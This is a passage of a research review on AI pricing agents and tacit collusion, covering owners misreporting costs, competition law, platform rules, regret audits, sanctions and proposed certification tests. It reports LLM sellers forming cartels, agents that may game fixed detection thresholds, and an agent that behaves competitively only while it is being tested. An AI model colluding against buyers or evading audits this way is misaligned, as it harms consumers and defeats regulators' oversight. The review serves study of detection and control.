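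In their Cournot example, the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2. Honest owners each sell 1/6 of a unit and earn 1/36. If one owner tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the dishonest owner's profit rises to 1/32. When both owners choose their reports strategically, each reports a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50.

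Understating the cost has the same effect as a sales bonus. In the market with a cost of 10, a bonus of 24 would correspond to a reported cost of −14, but Kolumbus and Nisan do not allow negative reports. Both owners would therefore report zero, which gives a price of 43.3 and profits of 1,444. This limit partly protects the owners' profits from their competition with each other, but buyers pay more than they would without it.

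An owner could briefly raise profit by correcting the false figure once the rival has cut back, but the rival's agent would then learn to expand again. The commitment comes from the time the rival needs to relearn, so it is strongest for patient owners.

In Kolumbus and Nisan's two-seller Cournot markets, it is rarely an equilibrium for both owners to report their costs honestly. It is an equilibrium only if both costs are zero, so neither owner can report less, or if one owner would produce nothing anyway. In some markets, the seller with the lower cost can understate that cost enough to drive the rival out. That seller then earns at least as much as it would if both were honest, and the price is no higher than it would be under honest reporting.

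The results differ in other games. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, manipulation leaves both owners better off and raises one owner's payoff from 2 to nearly 3. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to mismatch, an owner can often gain by misreporting to its agent if the other owner is honest, but when both misreport optimally, they earn the same as if both had been honest. In the joint project from the previous section, making one's own agent cooperative would lower the owner's payoff from 25 to 10, because a selfish partner's agent would defect anyway.

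In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that learning agents reverse the usual incentives in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and the textbook advice is to bid one's true value. Owners of learning agents, however, gain by misreporting their values in this auction. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so people normally have reason to bid less than their value, but owners of learning agents prefer to be truthful.

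In a price-setting market, owners would overstate their costs. If both sellers in the logit market reported a cost of 1.19 instead of 1, learners that reach the one-shot Nash price for those costs would charge about 1.64. Nisan's later theorem with Zerah, that some learners stay close to the Nash price, would still hold, but for the Nash price at the reported costs. Buyers therefore need the learner to receive true costs as well as use a competitive learning rule.

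Owners have a similar temptation to mislead their bargaining agents. Suppose an item costs a seller 40 and is worth 90 to a buyer, and their agents split the difference at 65. The seller can raise the price to 75 by telling its agent that the cost is 60. But if the seller reports a cost of 70 and the buyer reports a value of 60, their agents find no possible deal, and the owners miss out on a combined gain of 50. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose agents' preferences could lead to such a "race to the bottom".

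### Would agents that care about buyers survive?

An owner can choose an agent without solving any of these models by trying one, looking at the profit and then keeping or replacing it. The table shows what would happen if one owner tried an agent with a weight of 0.25 on buyers' surplus while its rival kept a selfish one.

| Market and timing | Buyer-friendly agent's owner | Selfish agent's owner | Each owner if both agents are selfish |
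|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, before rival adjusts | 1,469 | 1,143 | 1,600 |
| Quantities, after rival adjusts | 1,785 | 1,071 | 1,600 |
| Prices, before rival adjusts | 21.9 | 19.5 | 22.3 |
| Prices, after rival adjusts | 20.5 | 19.0 | 22.3 |

In the quantity market, the friendly agent would look like a mistake in a short trial but would earn more than a selfish agent in a longer one. Two owners who each chose the most profitable weight would settle at about 0.22, and the price would be about 36. In the price-setting market, an agent that cares about buyers lowers its owner's profit from the start, and the loss grows when the rival cuts its price in response, so an owner who compared profits before and after the trial would go back to a selfish agent.

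But the friendly agent's owner earns more than the rival in every row. Owners who copy the most successful firm would therefore adopt the friendly agent in both markets, even where this leaves them all poorer. Such copying would also spread undercutting among language models, because the cheaper seller earned more in Fish and colleagues' pairs with different instructions and in Lee's markets with Gemini and DeepSeek.

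In price-setting markets, selection may also favour agents that show concern for the wrong party, their owners' competitors. Potters and Yang cite evolutionary models by Bester and Güth (1998) and Possajennikov (2010), in which altruism towards the other player is stable when players respond to each other's moves in the same direction, as price setters usually do. Spite is stable when they respond in the opposite direction, as Cournot sellers do.

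Strong competition discourages any concern for buyers that costs the seller money. Fershtman and Judd observe that with free entry, a firm that departs from its profit-maximising output has average costs above the market price and loses money. A small seller cannot recover the cost by making its rivals cut back, because they barely notice it. Owners who selected agents on profit would also have dropped Erlei and Meub's joint-payoff sellers, which were honest but lost money.

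If owners select agents by profit, honesty may survive more easily than low prices. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between profit and misaligned emails, so this selection would neither remove the more honest models nor favour them.

Owners may also choose an agent for reasons other than profit. Kelsey (2006) modelled firms in which the people making decisions are also consumers and found that this reduces the usual monopoly distortion. Members of a consumer co-operative, for example, might keep an agent that earned less because it charged them lower prices.

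Delegation can change what owners are willing to do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which delegating to an autonomous agent helped people stick to a plan instead of reacting emotionally to others. It also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. One possible reason is that people may use a delegate to make unfair decisions for them without feeling morally responsible, as Potters and Yang write in their summary of an experiment by Hamman and colleagues (2010).

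## Can rules and market design make self-regarding agents safe?

Owners choose their agents' objectives, can change them overnight and rarely have to disclose them. A safeguard that depends on every seller running a well-meaning agent fails as soon as one seller chooses a selfish agent. The alternative is to leave the agents selfish and change which actions are profitable.

In *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers for methods that produce good outcomes even when each agent is "selfishly optimising" for its own goals. It does not expect to fund work in which agents share rewards, or work that assumes somebody must control how every agent is designed or trained. In a companion call, *Collusion*, it asks for tools to detect and prevent cooperation that people don't want. The two aims can conflict, since a device that lets business partners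 make binding commitments could also hold a cartel together.

### What competition law already reaches

In the United States, sellers generally break the law by agreeing on prices, but not by reaching high prices independently. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, trace how the courts came to require an express agreement. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, had explained in 1988 that he did not think parallel pricing was desirable, but could not see how a court would order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices.

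Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices alone are not enough. There must also be evidence that tends to exclude independent action. The Bay Street Triumvirate, the cartel that agents formed by email in the vending simulation, would supply plenty of such evidence, while two GPT-4 sellers that silently settle at 1.80 would supply almost none.

Most American cases about pricing software therefore concern what sellers share. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes the allegation that the software let landlords share confidential data and align their rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict RealPage's use of that data. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim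 that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade simply by licensing the same pricing software.

California went somewhat further with Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026. It covers pricing algorithms that are used by two or more parties and draw on competitors' data. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes cases easier to bring. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that plaintiffs no longer need direct evidence of a conspiracy at the outset. They must still prove a conspiracy or coercion to win, so the law probably wouldn't cover two shops whose agents independently learn not to undercut each other.

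European law similarly allows firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but not to coordinate with them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control. The firm is therefore liable for what the algorithm does, and could not excuse a cartel by saying that its agent had formed it.

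The UK Competition and Markets Authority took the same approach in 2016, when it fined Trod, an online poster seller. Trod and a competitor had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used repricing software to carry this out. In a 2018 working paper, the authority thought pricing algorithms were most likely to help collusion in markets already prone to it. Neither the fine nor the Commission's guidelines make tacit collusion illegal when firms do not coordinate.

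### Rewarding price cuts with visibility

An online marketplace can act without proving that sellers made an agreement, because it decides which offers shoppers see. In *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give more visibility to sellers that cut prices, both in theory and by testing them on Q-learners.

The logit market from the earlier experiments shows why a simple rule may not be enough. (The calculations here are original.) Suppose the marketplace displays only the cheapest seller and breaks ties at random. If the sellers competed only once, they would undercut each other until the price reached cost.

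In a repeated market, the two sellers would do best by both charging 1.80. Each would be on display half the time and earn 27.6 per period on average. A seller that charged slightly less would take over the display and earn about 55 per period until its rival retaliated by cutting its own price to cost. The cartel holds if the discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with 0.39 without the rule. Sellers with the usual discount factor of 0.95 could easily sustain it.

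Buyers' surplus would then be about 29, slightly less than the 33 under an ordinary cartel, because they would see only one of the two products. If the rule worked and the price fell to cost, their surplus would be about 100, compared with 72 at the ordinary Nash price.

Johnson and colleagues saw this turn-taking between sellers in their simulations. They found that low prices may require rules that also depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. For example, the marketplace could promise to display only the seller that undercuts its rival for a fixed time, as long as that seller does not raise its price again. In this example, 14 periods is enough to break a cartel with a discount factor of 0.95, because retaliation comes too late to deter undercutting.

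The marketplace operator also needs an incentive to keep prices low. Johnson and colleagues found that it can gain from such rules, but this depends on how it makes money. In the logit market, the sellers' total revenue is about 139 at the Nash price and 141 at the monopoly price, so an operator that takes a percentage of revenue would have little reason to prefer either price. It would lose money under a rule that displayed one seller at cost, because revenue would fall to 98.

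### Slower software and approved learning rules

Limiting how often sellers may change their prices would slow the detection and punishment of price cuts, which fast software can do almost immediately, but the incentive to collude survives even very slow repricing. In the Cournot market from the first section, the cartel needs a discount factor of at least 9/17. If firms discount money at 10 per cent a year, a rule would have to restrict them to one change every six or seven years before the grim trigger failed.

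A limit on how often sellers can change prices would do more to stop algorithms from learning to collude, but only if they learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners typically needed 850,000 periods, which would take over 2,300 years at one price change a day. The GPT-4 sellers that were charging the same price, 1.80, by the ninth round would need nine days.

A regulator could instead permit only certain learning rules, such as the domination-avoiding ones that provably end up near the Nash price in some markets. Someone would then have to check which rule each firm runs. Hartline and colleagues list several ways to do this, including formal proofs about the code, a standard set of tests, and a "pricing wrapper" that Chassang and Ortner (2023) proposed. The wrapper is a second program, attached to the firm's own, that ensures the combination has low regret.

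Inspecting code can expose trade secrets, and it reveals little about the behavior of a neural network. Tests cover only a tiny share of the situations a pricing program may encounter. Companies can also cheat on them. Hartline and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which hid its cars' real emissions during official tests.

### Auditing prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore propose auditing the data a seller's algorithm produces while it is in use. The audit tests for calibrated regret, their term for the swap regret defined earlier. A seller with low regret played close to its best short-run reply, so they consider it non-collusive.

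1. In every round, the seller's software records the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which it would have charged each possible price.
2. The auditor uses the rounds in which the software tried other prices to estimate what those prices would have sold in general.
3. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement and calculates the average gain.
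4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every production cost that is plausible in the industry and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The seller fails if even this figure is clearly too high. The statistical guarantee separates sellers whose true regret is below a chosen limit from those whose lowest plausible regret is at least twice that limit.

A seller in the logit market has a rival that always charges 1.90. In each of 1,000 rounds, the seller charges 1.90 with 90 per cent probability and 1.60 with 10 per cent probability. It sells about 37.4 units at the higher price and 66.5 at the lower one. The auditor multiplies sales in the 1.60 rounds by ten, to correct for their rarity, and averages over all 1,000 rounds. This gives an estimate of 66.5 units a round for a seller that always charged 1.60.

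If each unit costs 1, the seller earned 33.7 at the higher price and would have earned 39.9 at the lower one. Its regret is 6.2 in nine rounds out of ten, or 5.6 per round on average. The auditor did not need to know the demand formula, see the rival's prices or find any messages.

The first version of the audit required sellers to try every possible price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang relaxed this requirement in 2025, because a shop may have good reasons to avoid some prices. For example, it may prefer 2.99 to 3.00. Their version makes the worst assumption that fits the data. The seller in the example never tried 1.80, but sales don't rise when the price does, so it could have sold at most 66.5 units. The audit assumes it would have sold all 66.5 and credits that price with a profit of 53, although the true figure is 38.

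This puts the burden of proof on the seller. Language models have difficulty meeting it because they often settle on a price and rarely change it. A model that had settled on a perfectly competitive price could fail because it had not collected the evidence to prove that the price was competitive.

Unknown costs are a more serious gap, because a seller can look competitive by appearing to have higher costs than it really has. If the auditor accepts any cost up to 1.50, two sellers in the logit market can both charge 1.90 and pass, since 1.90 is the one-shot Nash price for sellers whose cost is 1.50. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learners. The audit correctly showed high regret when the range of plausible costs was narrow, but it showed low regret when the range extended far above the true cost.

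One proposal is to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry and to require outside vendors' software to record the cost it was given. An owner could still enter a false cost from the start, and Kolumbus and Nisan showed that owners of learning agents often have a reason to do so.

The audit has three other practical limits. The existing proofs require a lot of data, so it suits busy online markets better than a shop that changes its prices once a week. A seller also fails if its software is merely bad at maximising profit, which Hartline and colleagues think is acceptable because good software is easy to obtain. And the audit covers only what happened during a given period, so a firm that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program passes if the result is not to run it.

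Some sellers would fail the audit even though they maximise profit very well. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example, one seller keeps prices high by pricing at random, which is its best strategy given how its rival learns. It has high regret, so it would fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues also object to algorithms that choose prices by predicting how rivals will respond. The audit in effect requires firms to ignore their competitors' likely reactions, which is the order that Breyer thought no court could give. The audit makes such an order enforceable, but an owner might reasonably ask why its agent should ignore something true about the market.

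### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

Regulators can use audits to decide whom to penalise, but audits don't show whether penalties change how language models set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested this with three interventions on two sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same market and two prompt wordings as Fish and colleagues.

The first was a sentence in the prompt warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, though no penalties followed.

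The second was a real penalty that the sellers were not told about. A program deducted it from their reported profits. The penalty was the probability of detection, which rose when average prices stayed high, multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharges, which faded over time. The idea comes from a model by Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price but fixed fines do not.

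The third intervention added another seller, which set a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. The table gives average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds. The collusion index here is based on prices instead of profits, and for the third intervention it uses a lower Nash price of 1.39 to account for the extra competition.

| Intervention | Profit wording: price | Profit wording: index | Undercutting wording: price | Undercutting wording: index |
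|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

With the profit wording, the warning removed over half of the excess price and the penalty removed most of it. Each figure comes from only seven runs, so the difference between the warning and the penalty is uncertain.

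The penalty worked better than the sellers' incentives would suggest. Under Garra's formulas, two sellers that both charge the monopoly price of 1.93 would each eventually lose about 16 of their profit of 34 per round, leaving them worse off than at the Nash price. But the program penalizes small overcharges only lightly. Two sellers that both charged 1.65 would each keep about 26.9 after penalties, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price. The sellers could therefore still have gained by colluding at a lower price, which more capable models might find.

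A real regulator would also struggle to copy this penalty. Unlike the regret audit, the penalty uses the Nash and monopoly prices, which are known exactly in the experiment but would be hard to determine in a real market.

The third seller had the largest effect, although it did not try to undercut anyone. The lower Nash price accounts for only about 0.08 of the 0.40 drop with the profit wording. The third seller may have made it harder for the other two to follow each other's prices. However, someone would have to run and supply the extra shop. The two original sellers also charged less than was good for them, which Garra does not regard as an ideal target.

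### A written ban against enforced sanctions

*Institutional AI*, a January 2026 study, compared instructions with sanctions as ways to prevent collusion in the two-product Cournot market that Lin and colleagues had used. In that market, two firms can collude by each leaving one product to the other. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same model for both firms in three pairings and different models in the other three.

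Each pair played under three regimes. The first had no rules. The second added a written "constitution" to the prompt that forbade collusion and market division. The third used a "governance graph", a public file that lists each status a firm can have, what triggers a change of status, and the consequences. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and it could also work its way back.

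A program with fixed thresholds, not a language model, looked for suspicious patterns, including firms changing output in step, one firm dominating a product and a firm concentrating on one product. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could sell nothing for several rounds. Both firms received a notice of their status every round, and the program recorded each decision in a log that nobody could alter.

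The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their levels in the one-shot equilibrium. For example, a run scored 4 if specialisation was more than 150 per cent above its equilibrium level. Each regime had 90 runs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
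| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions reduced the average grade for all six pairs. The written ban lowered the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms.

Under these sanctions, a selfish firm complies even if it does not care about the rules, provided that p·S is at least as large as its gain from colluding, where p is the chance that the institution detects the collusion and S is the loss that follows. In the Cournot market from the first section, each seller gains 200 a round from the cartel. A fine of 35 per cent of the seller's 1,800 profit, or 630, deters it if the chance of detection is at least 32 per cent a round. If the chance is 10 per cent, the fine must be at least 2,000, which is more than the seller's entire profit for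 the round.

The threat alone was not enough in the experiment. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Some of the fall in profit must therefore come from fines rather than lower prices.

The main weakness of the result is that the grades measure almost the same things that the program punishes. Firms that learned to avoid specialising would get a better grade even if they kept total output low and prices high. Specialisation can also be efficient when each firm concentrates on the product it makes more cheaply, so punishing it could raise costs. Prices or buyers' surplus would be a better test. The researchers warn that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

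Fines did not clearly reduce collusion in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, where a small DeepSeek-R1 model acted as a "Warden" that could fine two sellers run by the same model. The collusion index was 0.39 with the Warden and 0.44 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The Warden's fines depended on its judgement and were generally a few per cent of profit. Garra's average penalty was also small by the end, at about 5 per cent of profit, but it would have taken nearly half of profit if the sellers had charged the monopoly price. How steeply a penalty rises with the overcharge seems to matter more than the average amount collected, although the experiments also used different models.

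### Certifying agents before they set prices

The same paper proposes requiring AI agents to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions, because two simpler safeguards fail: reading a firm's instructions and reading the agent's reasoning.

Telling agents to avoid collusion can raise prices. Two sellers using the small DeepSeek model charged 1.67 on average when told to maximise profit, and 1.90 when also told to avoid collusion. Their collusion index fell to 0.19, but only because they priced so badly that they lost sales, which left both buyers and sellers worse off. A regulator who read the prompt would have concluded that the firm was trying to obey the law. Similar prompts worked better with GPT-5.4, so this failure partly reflects a weak model.

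To test the agents' reasoning, the researchers altered the model's internal activity as it ran, adding a pattern associated with more or less collusive decisions. This moved the collusion index from 0.01 to 0.78. Yet a language model that read the agents' reasoning still put the chance of collusion at between 32 and 34 per cent, and a panel of seven models did no better at detecting the change. The written reasoning was therefore useless as evidence of collusion in this experiment.

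The proposed certificate would depend on the prices an agent sets and the profits it earns in simulated markets. The agent would have to price near the Nash level against varied opponents, including copies of itself and sellers known to collude. Pricing so high that it loses money would not count as competing. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often so developers could not train for them. The certificate would cover a fixed prompt template, and further training or extra instructions would void it.

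The paper answers four groups of objections. One objection is that simulated markets are too simple to predict what happens in real ones. The paper replies that nobody can measure excess profit exactly in a real market, because the demand curve is unknown, and that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. This reply is only half convincing, because real markets also have features that hinder collusion, such as unpredictable entry and exit by competitors, which weakened collusion in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

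A second objection is that the agents only do what human managers may lawfully do. The paper replies that the law tolerates this conduct in the belief that people are bad at tacit collusion. Breyer's concern about remedies would remain, but certification partly avoids it because a regulator can withdraw an agent's certificate without telling a court what price the firm should have charged.

Courts already use economic evidence to infer agreements, so others may think that existing law is flexible enough. But high prices and stable market shares often have innocent causes, and the agents leave no trace of intent that courts could use to distinguish those cases from collusion.

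The last group of objections is that technical fixes, competition between AI vendors or monitoring after release will solve the problem. The paper replies that the agents colluded despite randomness and instructions not to, that firms will buy whatever raises their profits, and that monitoring requires observable violations. It dismisses monitoring too quickly, because the regret audit looks for evidence of collusion in prices and sales, needs no evidence of intent, and can catch an agent that changes its behaviour after a test.

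An agent that recognises a certification test could price competitively until it has passed. The paper suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, since its written reasoning may not reveal it. An honest agent could also pass and then overcharge because its owner enters an inflated cost, so a certificate would have to cover the owner's figures as well as the prompt.
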